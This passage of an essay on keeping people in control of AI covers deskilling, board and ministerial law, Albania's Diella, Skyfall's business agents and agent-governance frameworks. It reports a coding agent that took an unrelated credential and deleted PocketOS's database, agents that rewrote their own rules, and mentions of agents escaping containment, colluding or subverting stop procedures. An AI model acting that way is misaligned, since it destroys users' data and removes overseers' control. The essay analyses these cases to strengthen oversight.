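A person can step in usefully only if she can still tell good work from bad. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, threatens this ability. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

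Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used the tool in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

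| Period and type of examination | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. One explanation is that the doctors came to rely on the tool to direct their attention and searched less carefully when it was off.

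The study was observational, however, and does not establish that AI caused the fall in detection. The centres recorded 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Detection with AI in the second period was lower than detection without it in the first, although such tools usually help doctors find more adenomas. This could mean that the doctors' own searching had got worse in both kinds of examination, but it could equally mean that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The study is still a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere.

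### Never learning the skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a related randomised experiment, which tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. The participants were 52 programmers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for a year or more, according to InfoQ (2026), but none knew Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each programmer completed two tasks with Trio and then took a quiz. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks.

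Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less, though press accounts often describe it as "17% lower". The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill these programmers would need to supervise an AI that writes code. Anthropic, which published the study, gives this as a reason for concern.

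The AI group saved little time in return. According to Engineer's Codex, a blog that analysed the paper, the median time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. Because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the difference in scores is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish comparison. But they took the quiz right after a short session, so the results don't show whether the gap would have persisted over months of work.

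Programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The programmers chose their own approach, however, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or able.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) finds a similar split among competitive programmers. Yao looked for signs of AI help in their online practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries to fix errors. Among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, a university programming contest that forbids AI, those whose practice shifted further towards these signs tended to perform better without AI. Yao's explanation is that qualifying had already filtered out people who let AI do their practice, leaving those who used it to learn more. These signs are only indirect evidence of AI use, and the finding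 is a correlation. Still, two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them could do it alone, so a manager cannot judge a reviewer's skill from assisted work.

There is little evidence of lasting effects at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap cannot be attributed to AI.

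### Attempts to keep reviewers alert and skilled

Some remedies change how reviewers receive the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them make their own decision first. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI only explained its advice. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that lets staff choose their own tools may get less effective ones.

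Airport security services also use threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she missed one. Screeners therefore see threats often enough to keep expecting them, and managers can measure what share they catch. Anthropic's planted command worked similarly. A deployer under the AI Act could use such tests to check whether its overseers notice errors, provided no planted case affects a real person.

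Aviation has the longest experience of having people practise without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions allowed, after seeing an increase in manual flying errors. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

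Occasional manual work may therefore preserve skill at routine operations better than the judgement a supervisor needs. A buyer who signs one contract in twenty without the software's help would gain little from only typing out the usual terms. She would have to decide what to ask for, interpret the supplier's replies and recognise a bad offer. The Polish results also suggest that unaided work may not be enough. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, and if the fall in detection was a loss of skill, that much practice did not prevent it. Airline pilots, unlike most office workers, also have to pass regular simulator checks, so an airline can find out that a skill has faded before a pilot needs it in flight.

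## Laws that reserve directorships and public office for people

The reviewers in the last section mostly checked one decision at a time. Company and constitutional law also reserve some of the highest offices, such as a seat on a board or in a cabinet, for people. These rules ensure that a person holds formal authority over the organisation's software and that others can sue or dismiss that person when it goes wrong. They do not ensure that this person makes the decisions, because a director can do little more than sign documents, as some did long before companies had AI.

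### Who may sit on a board

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires only one natural person on each board, so the other directors can be companies. Parliament legislated in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but a decade later the ban had not taken effect. Software cannot be a director in either place, because it is neither a human being nor a legal entity.

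A rule that directors must be people can achieve little by itself. In the 1990s, for example, residents of Sark, a small Channel Island, sold their services as directors of companies that other people controlled. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified one of them, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. If he had spent 2,000 hours a year on these directorships, each company would have received about an hour and a half of his time a year. He was a natural person with all the powers of a director, so he satisfied the rule. The court could act against him only because directors also have a duty to take part in running the company.

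### What directors may delegate

Delaware law lets directors delegate work to officers and committees, and it protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute describes these experts as persons, so it is unclear whether it also protects directors who rely on advice from an AI system that no human expert has checked.

In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the court held that directors may trust their staff to a reasonable extent, but must understand the business well enough to supervise the work they have delegated. The case followed the collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost more than £800 million. By the court's reasoning, directors who let software approve loans would not have to read every application, but they would need to know roughly how the software decides, what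 limits it has and who would tell them if it failed.

Delaware's courts are more lenient. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later rulings, directors are liable for poor supervision only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a way of learning about problems, or set one up and consciously ignored it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused three deaths from listeria, because on the facts alleged the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety. A board that receives a monthly report on its AI system's errors might pass the *Caremark* test even if the directors understand little of the report.

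Signing a document without reading it can be negligent too. In *Re D'Jan of London* (1993), a company director signed an insurance form that his broker had filled in wrongly. After a fire, the insurer refused to pay, and the court held the director partly liable for the loss. But the judge added that a director might be excused from reading all of a 60-page contract if a solicitor had assured him that it followed the board's instructions. A director who signs a document relying on an AI system's half-page summary falls somewhere between these two cases, and his liability would depend largely on whether he had good reason to trust the summary.

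### Named responsibility in financial firms

A board shares responsibility among its members, so each of them can claim that a failure was somebody else's job. The UK's Senior Managers regime is meant to prevent this in financial firms. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other firms in the sector. Regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and the firm must set out in writing what each one is responsible for.

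If the firm breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area. They must show that he did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped this before the regime began. Unlike the subpostmasters, however, the regulators can compel a firm to hand over its records.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by an outside supplier, and many customers could not use their accounts, some for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. A manager who rents an AI agent from a vendor could be in a similar position,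 because he remains responsible for checking the vendor's assurances.

### A company with no members

These rules about directors do not apply to every kind of company. An American limited liability company (LLC) needs no board, and its owners, called members, can set most of its rules in an operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and in later papers that software could end up controlling such a company permanently. His argument has four steps.

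1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and perhaps some money, to the company.
4. She gives up her membership. The company now has no members, but the agreement still applies.

The company is a legal person, so it could own property, sign contracts and go to court on the program's instructions without the program becoming a legal person itself.

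A uniform law, which many states have adopted in some form, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which an operating agreement can override. He also suggests that two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so that neither is ever without a member.

In such a company, nobody would have the authority to order a change. Outsiders might notice an error, but they would have to persuade a court to intervene.

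LoPucki (2018) warns in *Algorithmic Entities* that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism, because punishment would not deter a program the way it deters people. A company would also give the program an identity it could trade under without revealing that no human was in charge. LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to a place with weaker rules. Governments that compete for registrations also have little reason to be strict.

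The US and UK governments have since moved in different directions on identifying who controls a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a recent duty to report their real owners. In November 2025 the UK began requiring company directors to verify their identity.

Scherer (2019), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejects Bayern's reading of the law. He argues that the statutes assume an LLC has members and that courts are unlikely to let one exist permanently without them. Bayern defended his view the same year in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* A practical reply to LoPucki is that a criminal who wants to hide behind a company can already pay someone to be its director, as the owners of the Sark companies did, so a memberless company may add little danger for now. A program would also need a bank account and rented servers, and courts can order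 the firms that provide them to cut it off. This reply is weaker if programs can get money and computing power without firms that obey such orders.

No court is known to have settled the question, and legislatures have only partly addressed it. A 2021 Wyoming law allowed software to manage some LLCs whose rules are written into computer code, but only if the code can be updated. Idaho and Utah have barred legal personhood for AI, but that does not clearly rule out Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the program only controls it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address control more directly by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers.

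### Albania's virtual minister

The best-known appointment of an AI system to public office took place in Albania in September 2025, when the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as a minister in his new government. Diella had been an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, since January. Its new task was to rid public procurement of corruption, which the European Union expects Albania to fight before it can join. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's argument that technology doesn't have friends, accept coffee or fear reprisals.

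Courthouse News reported at the time that legal experts said Diella's official status might still need work. Diella's legal basis was a clause in two presidential decrees, one appointing the prime minister and the other his cabinet. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the clause made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. The opposition called this unconstitutional, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. When the government first presented a speech by Diella in parliament, Rama used his own speaking time for it because the decree placed Diella among his responsibilities (Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

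Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the clause in the Constitutional Court, which rejected their case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. The majority did not examine the merits. It held that the clause applied only to the prime minister, so it was not the kind of general rule the court can review on such a request. It also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* therefore stresses that the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

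According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the majority nevertheless took the view that Diella is a data-processing tool without legal personality, and that using such a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who holds a power by law stays responsible for decisions made with AI. Public bodies must also keep the system under human oversight and be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated its data.

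Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as a minister is more than a matter of image. Their concern is understandable. According to passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority reasoned that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. Oddly, this lets the government go on calling it a minister, although the title gives it no power.

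It is less clear who would be responsible for a particular tender. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (September 2026) reported that no named person was legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The court says only in general terms that responsibility lies with whichever official has the legal power over the tender. The decrees name only Rama, who is responsible for the system as a whole.

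The question has not yet mattered much in practice. ABC Color reported that after a year Diella had no staff or budget and that its role in procurement was still in development. Its documented work consists mainly of helping people on the portal. In a government video about a new centralised procurement system, described in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claims to have had more than 3 million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 documents. These government figures do not concern decisions about who wins a contract.

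The system's independence from corrupt officials is also doubtful. The National Agency for Information Society built Diella and is due to run it. *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* summarises an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists who report on corruption. Prosecutors suspect the agency's director and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They also suspect the group of having a businessman abducted in August 2025. His kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he withdrew complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. No court has convicted the suspects, and the tenders in question do not cover Diella's development.

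The digital policy expert Erjon Curraj told OCCRP that even an incorruptible program depends on the people who choose its data and maintain it. If Diella starts to assess bids, some authority over public contracts may move from procurement officers to this agency. Complaints from losing bidders would then be one of the few ways to detect tampering with the system.

The government also faces a lawsuit over Diella's appearance. The actor Anila Bisha had agreed to lend her face and voice to the portal's assistant but says she never agreed to their use for a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reported the lawsuit in February. Bisha is asking for €1 million. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately, but the main case was continuing in March, according to Ta Nea.

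### A board observer and an AI that runs companies

In February 2024 the International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer. IHC said Aiden would analyse the company's data and economic trends and advise the directors during meetings. An observer has no vote, so the appointment did not conflict with rules about who may be a director. The directors remain responsible for any advice they follow, but if they all rely on Aiden's analysis, the board may usually follow its advice. Outsiders could judge Aiden's influence only if IHC published how often the board had rejected its advice.

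Other companies, including the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft and the Polish drinks company Dictador, have announced AI chief executives. In The Business Times article *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, two management professors call these announcements "probably publicity stunts".

In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a start-up based in San Francisco and Toronto, announced that it would buy a small software business and try to make it fully autonomous. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports a budget of up to $1 million and a target of doubling revenue within six months. The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. According to Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026), Skyfall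 AI would reduce human involvement gradually.

Skyfall's technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, was more cautious. Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* quotes him as saying that people should always remain responsible to some extent. But people who remain responsible while the AI makes nearly all the decisions will have to answer for choices they did not make.

By November, people had a larger role than in the July plan. In *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a network of AI agents called Steve-001 now runs three small digital businesses, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Monthly revenue has grown by 127.7% at one business, but at another it is still 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it. Skyfall has owned the third too briefly to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures, and they do not show how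 the businesses would have done under human managers. In a business simulation that Skyfall published in late 2025, human players did several times better than the leading AI agents.

Stanciuc also describes an error that the system corrected without a person. During a website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth. One of them lacked the access it needed to make the change. The system eventually rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disagreements. This was a sensible repair, but the owner's right to approve important decisions is secure only if the agents cannot rewrite the rules that define which decisions are important.

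Carrying on without the system could be harder. Skyfall looked for companies run by their owners or a handful of workers, and planned to offer any workers a "generous departure package", so the people who knew how to run each business would be gone.

| | Diella | Aiden Insight | Steve-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public role | Government minister | Board observer | Runs three businesses |
| Legal power of its own | None | None | None |
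| Who answers for decisions | The official with legal power over the decision | IHC's directors | The companies and the people who direct them |
| Documented work | Helping people use a government portal | Advising the board | Running the businesses day to day |

An AI system's title is a poor guide to its influence. Steve-001 holds no office that the law reserves for people, yet it appears to make far more decisions than Albania's virtual minister.

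### Signing for decisions and taking the blame

Laws that reserve directorships and public office for people could do harm if they only provide somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this danger. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

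A crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how this can happen. One of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that Uber's poor safety procedures had also contributed. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, which people do badly.

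A director could end up in the same position. The Business Times article discusses Sam Altman's remark that he could remain OpenAI's public face while AI did most of the work of leading the company. It compares this with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, except that the AI would be hidden behind the human.

The main reply is that people who may be penalised for a mistake have a reason to look for it. Aghion and Tirole's model can include this incentive. In the earlier example of a good purchasing agent, a manager gained only 0.28B per contract from knowing the facts herself. Suppose that one contract in 20 would bring her a personal penalty that checking would have prevented, and that avoiding the penalty is worth 4B to her. Her gain from checking then rises by 0.2B per contract, to 0.48B. But the penalty does not give her more time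 to check. If she can study only a tenth of the contracts, she needs the power to slow the software down or to refuse responsibility for contracts she has not seen.

Some experiments support this reply. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. An earlier experiment with professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had mixed results. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference, but those who felt more accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers did not determine who felt more accountable, so these pilots may simply have been more careful people.

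Neither experiment involved directors, who also have more protection from the consequences. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The next year, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid out of their own pockets. Insurance or the company usually covered the cost. Directors can still lose their reputations, but they face less financial risk than the law on paper suggests.

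The Senior Managers regime answers part of Elish's objection, because it places responsibility on someone senior enough to change the system, and the test is whether that person took reasonable steps. Most firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed for a 2020 review said the regime had improved behaviour, but this is weak evidence because they were describing their own conduct to their regulator. Albania could still borrow the idea if Diella starts to assess bids. Rama cannot check every public tender, but a named official could, if given the time to examine bids and the power to reject Diella's assessments.

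## How companies divide decisions between staff and AI agents

A manager can answer for an AI agent's work only if her company has decided what the agent may do alone and what it must bring to her. The law mostly leaves this division to the company. Singapore's government published detailed advice on it in January 2026, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, followed in February. The World Economic Forum has also published guidance for boards and for companies that adopt agents.

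### What Singapore recommends

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean regulator, wrote the government's advice, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The launch statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. By May, the framework had reached version 1.5, which incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It is meant for both firms that build their own agents and firms that buy them.

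A company should first ask whether a task suits an agent. IMDA's test combines the severity of a possible error with its likelihood. Errors are more serious if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes irreversible actions. They are more likely if the agent plans its own work, the task is complex, or the agent's supplier reveals little about it. Some tasks are better left to an ordinary program with fixed steps.

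Dayos, which sells automation software, applied a similar test to its own IT support desk. It scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
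| 30% | Updates to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose; an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releasing new software, security changes | Nothing |

The hard part of such a scheme is deciding what counts as reversible. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but doing so does not recover a file that someone copied in the meantime.

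For tasks given to an agent, IMDA recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, plus any others the user chooses. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, a company can require a written reason for approvals as well as refusals, so that the process doesn't favour the agent's proposal.

IMDA's January version told companies to audit human oversight regularly but gave no method. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent performs well. Planting known errors, as airport security services do, would help show which, but IMDA does not suggest this.

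Version 1.5 also recommends that the system refuse an agent's action by default when no approver is available or no policy covers the action. OpenAI adopted a similar principle for serious alerts after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How the Berkeley and World Economic Forum guidance differs

IMDA focuses mainly on agents that make mistakes or that outsiders manipulate. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity gives more attention to agents that work against their supervisors. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the centre considers controls designed around a single AI model inadequate for agents. The centre's Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile extends a general risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The profile's eight risk categories include loss of control and human-computer interaction,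 according to *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, an article by the compliance company Speeki.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) says the profile identifies real risks, such as agents that subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude. But it objects that the proposed controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". For example, a stop procedure does little to restrain an agent that can rewrite it. The concern is plausible because Skyfall's network of business agents rewrote its own rules to settle a disagreement, although that change was harmless.

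The objection is weaker against limits that the agent cannot edit. IMDA also prefers these, and says a company should block a tool instead of instructing the agent not to use it. But OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, so a company that uses very capable agents cannot be certain that even these limits will hold.

Some of Berkeley's risks are also hard to test for. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* argues that the evaluations most organisations use do not reliably detect collusion or the pursuit of long-term goals. Under the NIST framework, organisations should document any risk they cannot measure. This record at least shows a board which risks good test results do not rule out.

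The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, focuses more on who authorises an agent. Its main tool is a profile for each deployment that combines the delegation policy, the system's design and its supervision, so that auditors can check what the company delegated. The playbook recommends authorising and monitoring every deployment separately, because a company's agents may share one underlying model and therefore its weaknesses.

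In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article on the Forum's website, Sharma (2026) argues that the main risk for boards lies in how directors decide what to delegate. Sharma says that boards are handing decisions to autonomous systems while keeping rules built for human judgement, and that they must give up "the illusion of total control". This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a board that accepts partial control still has to name the decisions it will not hand over.

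### What is binding and what anyone has tested

None of these documents is binding. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, companies may ignore Singapore's framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Berkeley profile builds on a voluntary NIST framework, and the World Economic Forum has no power to make rules. The guidance could still gain legal weight indirectly, for example if a customer requires a supplier to follow it or a court consults it when deciding whether a manager took reasonable care. Duties such as those in the EU's AI Act apply separately.

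IMDA's framework describes a test in which Google and three Singaporean agencies tried out agents that operate a computer as a person would. When an agent filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. In another task, it sometimes opened web pages at the request of a hostile chatbot. The testers traced the first problem through logs of the agent's reasoning at each step, and found that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew.

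In the other test, the consultancy Knovel checked whether an agent at City Developments, a property company, would reveal information to employees not authorised to see it. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights and compared the answers they received. The framework describes this method but not the result.

These tests cover particular agents and faults. They do not compare companies that follow the framework with companies that don't, so they cannot show how much harm it prevents. Companies supplied most of the other examples after IMDA invited them to demonstrate responsible use, so failures are more likely to come to light in other ways.

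### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a public post. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. According to Techlomedia's *AI deletes production database* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task. Without asking for help, it used a more powerful credential it found in an unrelated file and deleted the storage that held both the database and its backups.

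The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS's most recent other backup was three months old. Before the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported the loss of months of data. Railway's chief executive helped to restore the data within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's post, which reached 4.5 million views, was already attracting attention by then, and a less visible customer might have waited longer.

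TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) cautions that some details of the story come from the agent's own explanation, which may be wrong. Crane also had an interest in how people divided the blame. He wrote of "systemic failures" by the AI and cloud companies, but PocketOS had left the credential where the agent could find it, apparently without knowing how much access it gave.

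Three ordinary measures would have limited the damage. With a credential that had narrow permissions, the agent could not have deleted the live database. A separate backup that the agent could not reach would have let PocketOS restore its data without Railway's help. Railway's system could also have required confirmation before an irreversible deletion. That confirmation would have had to come from a person, because an agent trying to finish its task might have confirmed its own request.

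Other measures would have made little difference. Nobody watching the agent could have read the command, understood it and intervened in nine seconds. A spending cap would not have applied, since deleting data costs nothing. A log would have helped Crane explain the loss but not prevent it. For fast and irreversible actions, a company therefore has to rely on limits set before the agent starts.

### What each measure preserves

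The guidance and the earlier cases suggest eleven measures, each of which preserves something that an organisation needs in order to correct an agent.

| Measure | What it preserves | IMDA's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Someone with the authority to order a change | Tie each agent to a user, a department or a supervising agent |
| Approval thresholds | A human decision before the action takes effect | Yes |
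| Narrow permissions | A limit that holds when nobody is watching | Yes |
| Spending caps | A known maximum loss | Only as a company's example |
| Reversible actions first | Time to notice and undo an error | Treat reversibility as a risk factor |
| Separate agents for proposing and checking | A second assessment of each proposal | Consider agents that monitor other agents |
| Logs a person can read | The ability to understand an error | Yes, with records that nobody can delete |
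| Autonomy extended in stages | A chance to learn while errors affect few people | Yes |
| A right for staff to halt the agent | A stop that need not wait for a senior manager | Ways to take agents offline, but no staff right |
| Fallback capacity with rehearsed shutdowns | The ability to carry on without the agent | Training and fallback solutions, but no rehearsals |
| Contracts that allow an exit | The freedom to replace a supplier | Terms on security, performance and data, but not on leaving |

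A department can't replace a named owner because, like a board, it spreads responsibility across too many people. At PwC Singapore, a person called the "use case owner" is responsible for whether the firm's report-writing agents suit the task and whether people supervise them properly, while a separate team builds and maintains the agents. An owner like this also needs the power to make that team change the agents.

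Approval thresholds and spending caps work best together. Suppose an agent needs approval for any purchase above $1,000. It can still place 50 orders of $900 each, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. Before each monthly payroll run at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the head of human resources sets the maximum total that the payroll agent may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything above it. A cap limits the size of an error but doesn't show whether the agent paid the right people, so Terminal 3 also restricts which employee records the agent can use.

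Companies have to maintain narrow permissions, because an employee may give an agent extra access to finish an urgent job and forget to withdraw it. IMDA therefore recommends permissions that expire, a central register of agents, and a rule that users cannot give an agent more access than they have themselves. Similarly, the drug company MSD by default lets agents built into other companies' software act only within the supplier's own system.

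A checking agent needs more information than the AI supervisor in Anthropic's shop had. At Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, an agent answers security questionnaires, and two automatic checks compare each answer with the documents the agent retrieved. If an answer still fails after three attempts, the system stops working on it. The company also found that the agent had relied on expired documents. A checker that reads the same outdated policy would approve the wrong answer, so the company organised the documents to give the agent only current ones.

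IMDA acknowledges that companies struggle to find useful information in the huge logs that agents produce. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. A readable log should therefore begin with facts that people can verify, such as what the agent changed, which permission it used, what information it had and who approved the action. Subpostmasters could have used such a record to challenge Horizon's figures.

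GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, extended autonomy in stages when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During this trial, GovTech built central monitoring and had testers attack its safeguards, and only then began to include other agencies. Extending access should depend on evidence from monitoring and testing, because a period without reported errors may just mean that nobody looked for them. IMDA also advises a full review after a major change such as a new underlying model, which may behave differently from the old one.

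IMDA's weakest measures are those for stopping an agent and working without it. IMDA wants companies to be able to take agents offline and to tell users whom to contact. The Amazon manager who asked for staffing software to be turned off also had a contact, but he could not stop the software himself. A right to halt would let him stop the agent at his own site before explaining why, and would protect him from punishment if he acted in good faith. The company would have to accept some unnecessary stops.

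IMDA recognises that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, and recommends training to preserve their core skills. A company could test whether the training had worked by switching an agent off for one afternoon every three months and noting how many cases staff completed, which records they could not open, and which payments they had no permission to make. Such a test would have shown Andon Market that its shop assistants could not sell a mug.

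A rehearsal should also cover losing the supplier. To replace a supplier, a company needs enough time to move, and its data, logs and written procedures in a form that another system or its own staff can use. IMDA advises companies to look for alternatives when a supplier offers too little control, but this advice is most useful before they sign a contract, because a company that has already built its work around one agent has less power to negotiate.

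### How many errors reviewers can catch

Approval thresholds also depend on how much work reviewers can do. Take an imaginary insurer whose agent decides 4,000 small claims a day. If each claim takes a person three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 200 hours, or 25 people working eight hours each. If the agent instead passes 5% of the claims to staff, they have 200 to review, which takes ten hours.

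If 2% of the agent's 4,000 daily decisions are wrong, it makes 80 errors a day. If half of these are among the claims it passes to reviewers, and the reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, they correct 80 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28 errors and 52 remain.

Selecting which claims to review catches more errors than choosing them at random. A random 5% of claims would contain only four errors, and reviewers would catch about three of them. Selection also makes the reviewers' job easier. One in five of the claims they see contains an error, compared with one in 50 overall, so they have a reason to keep looking.

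The insurer could improve on this in several ways.

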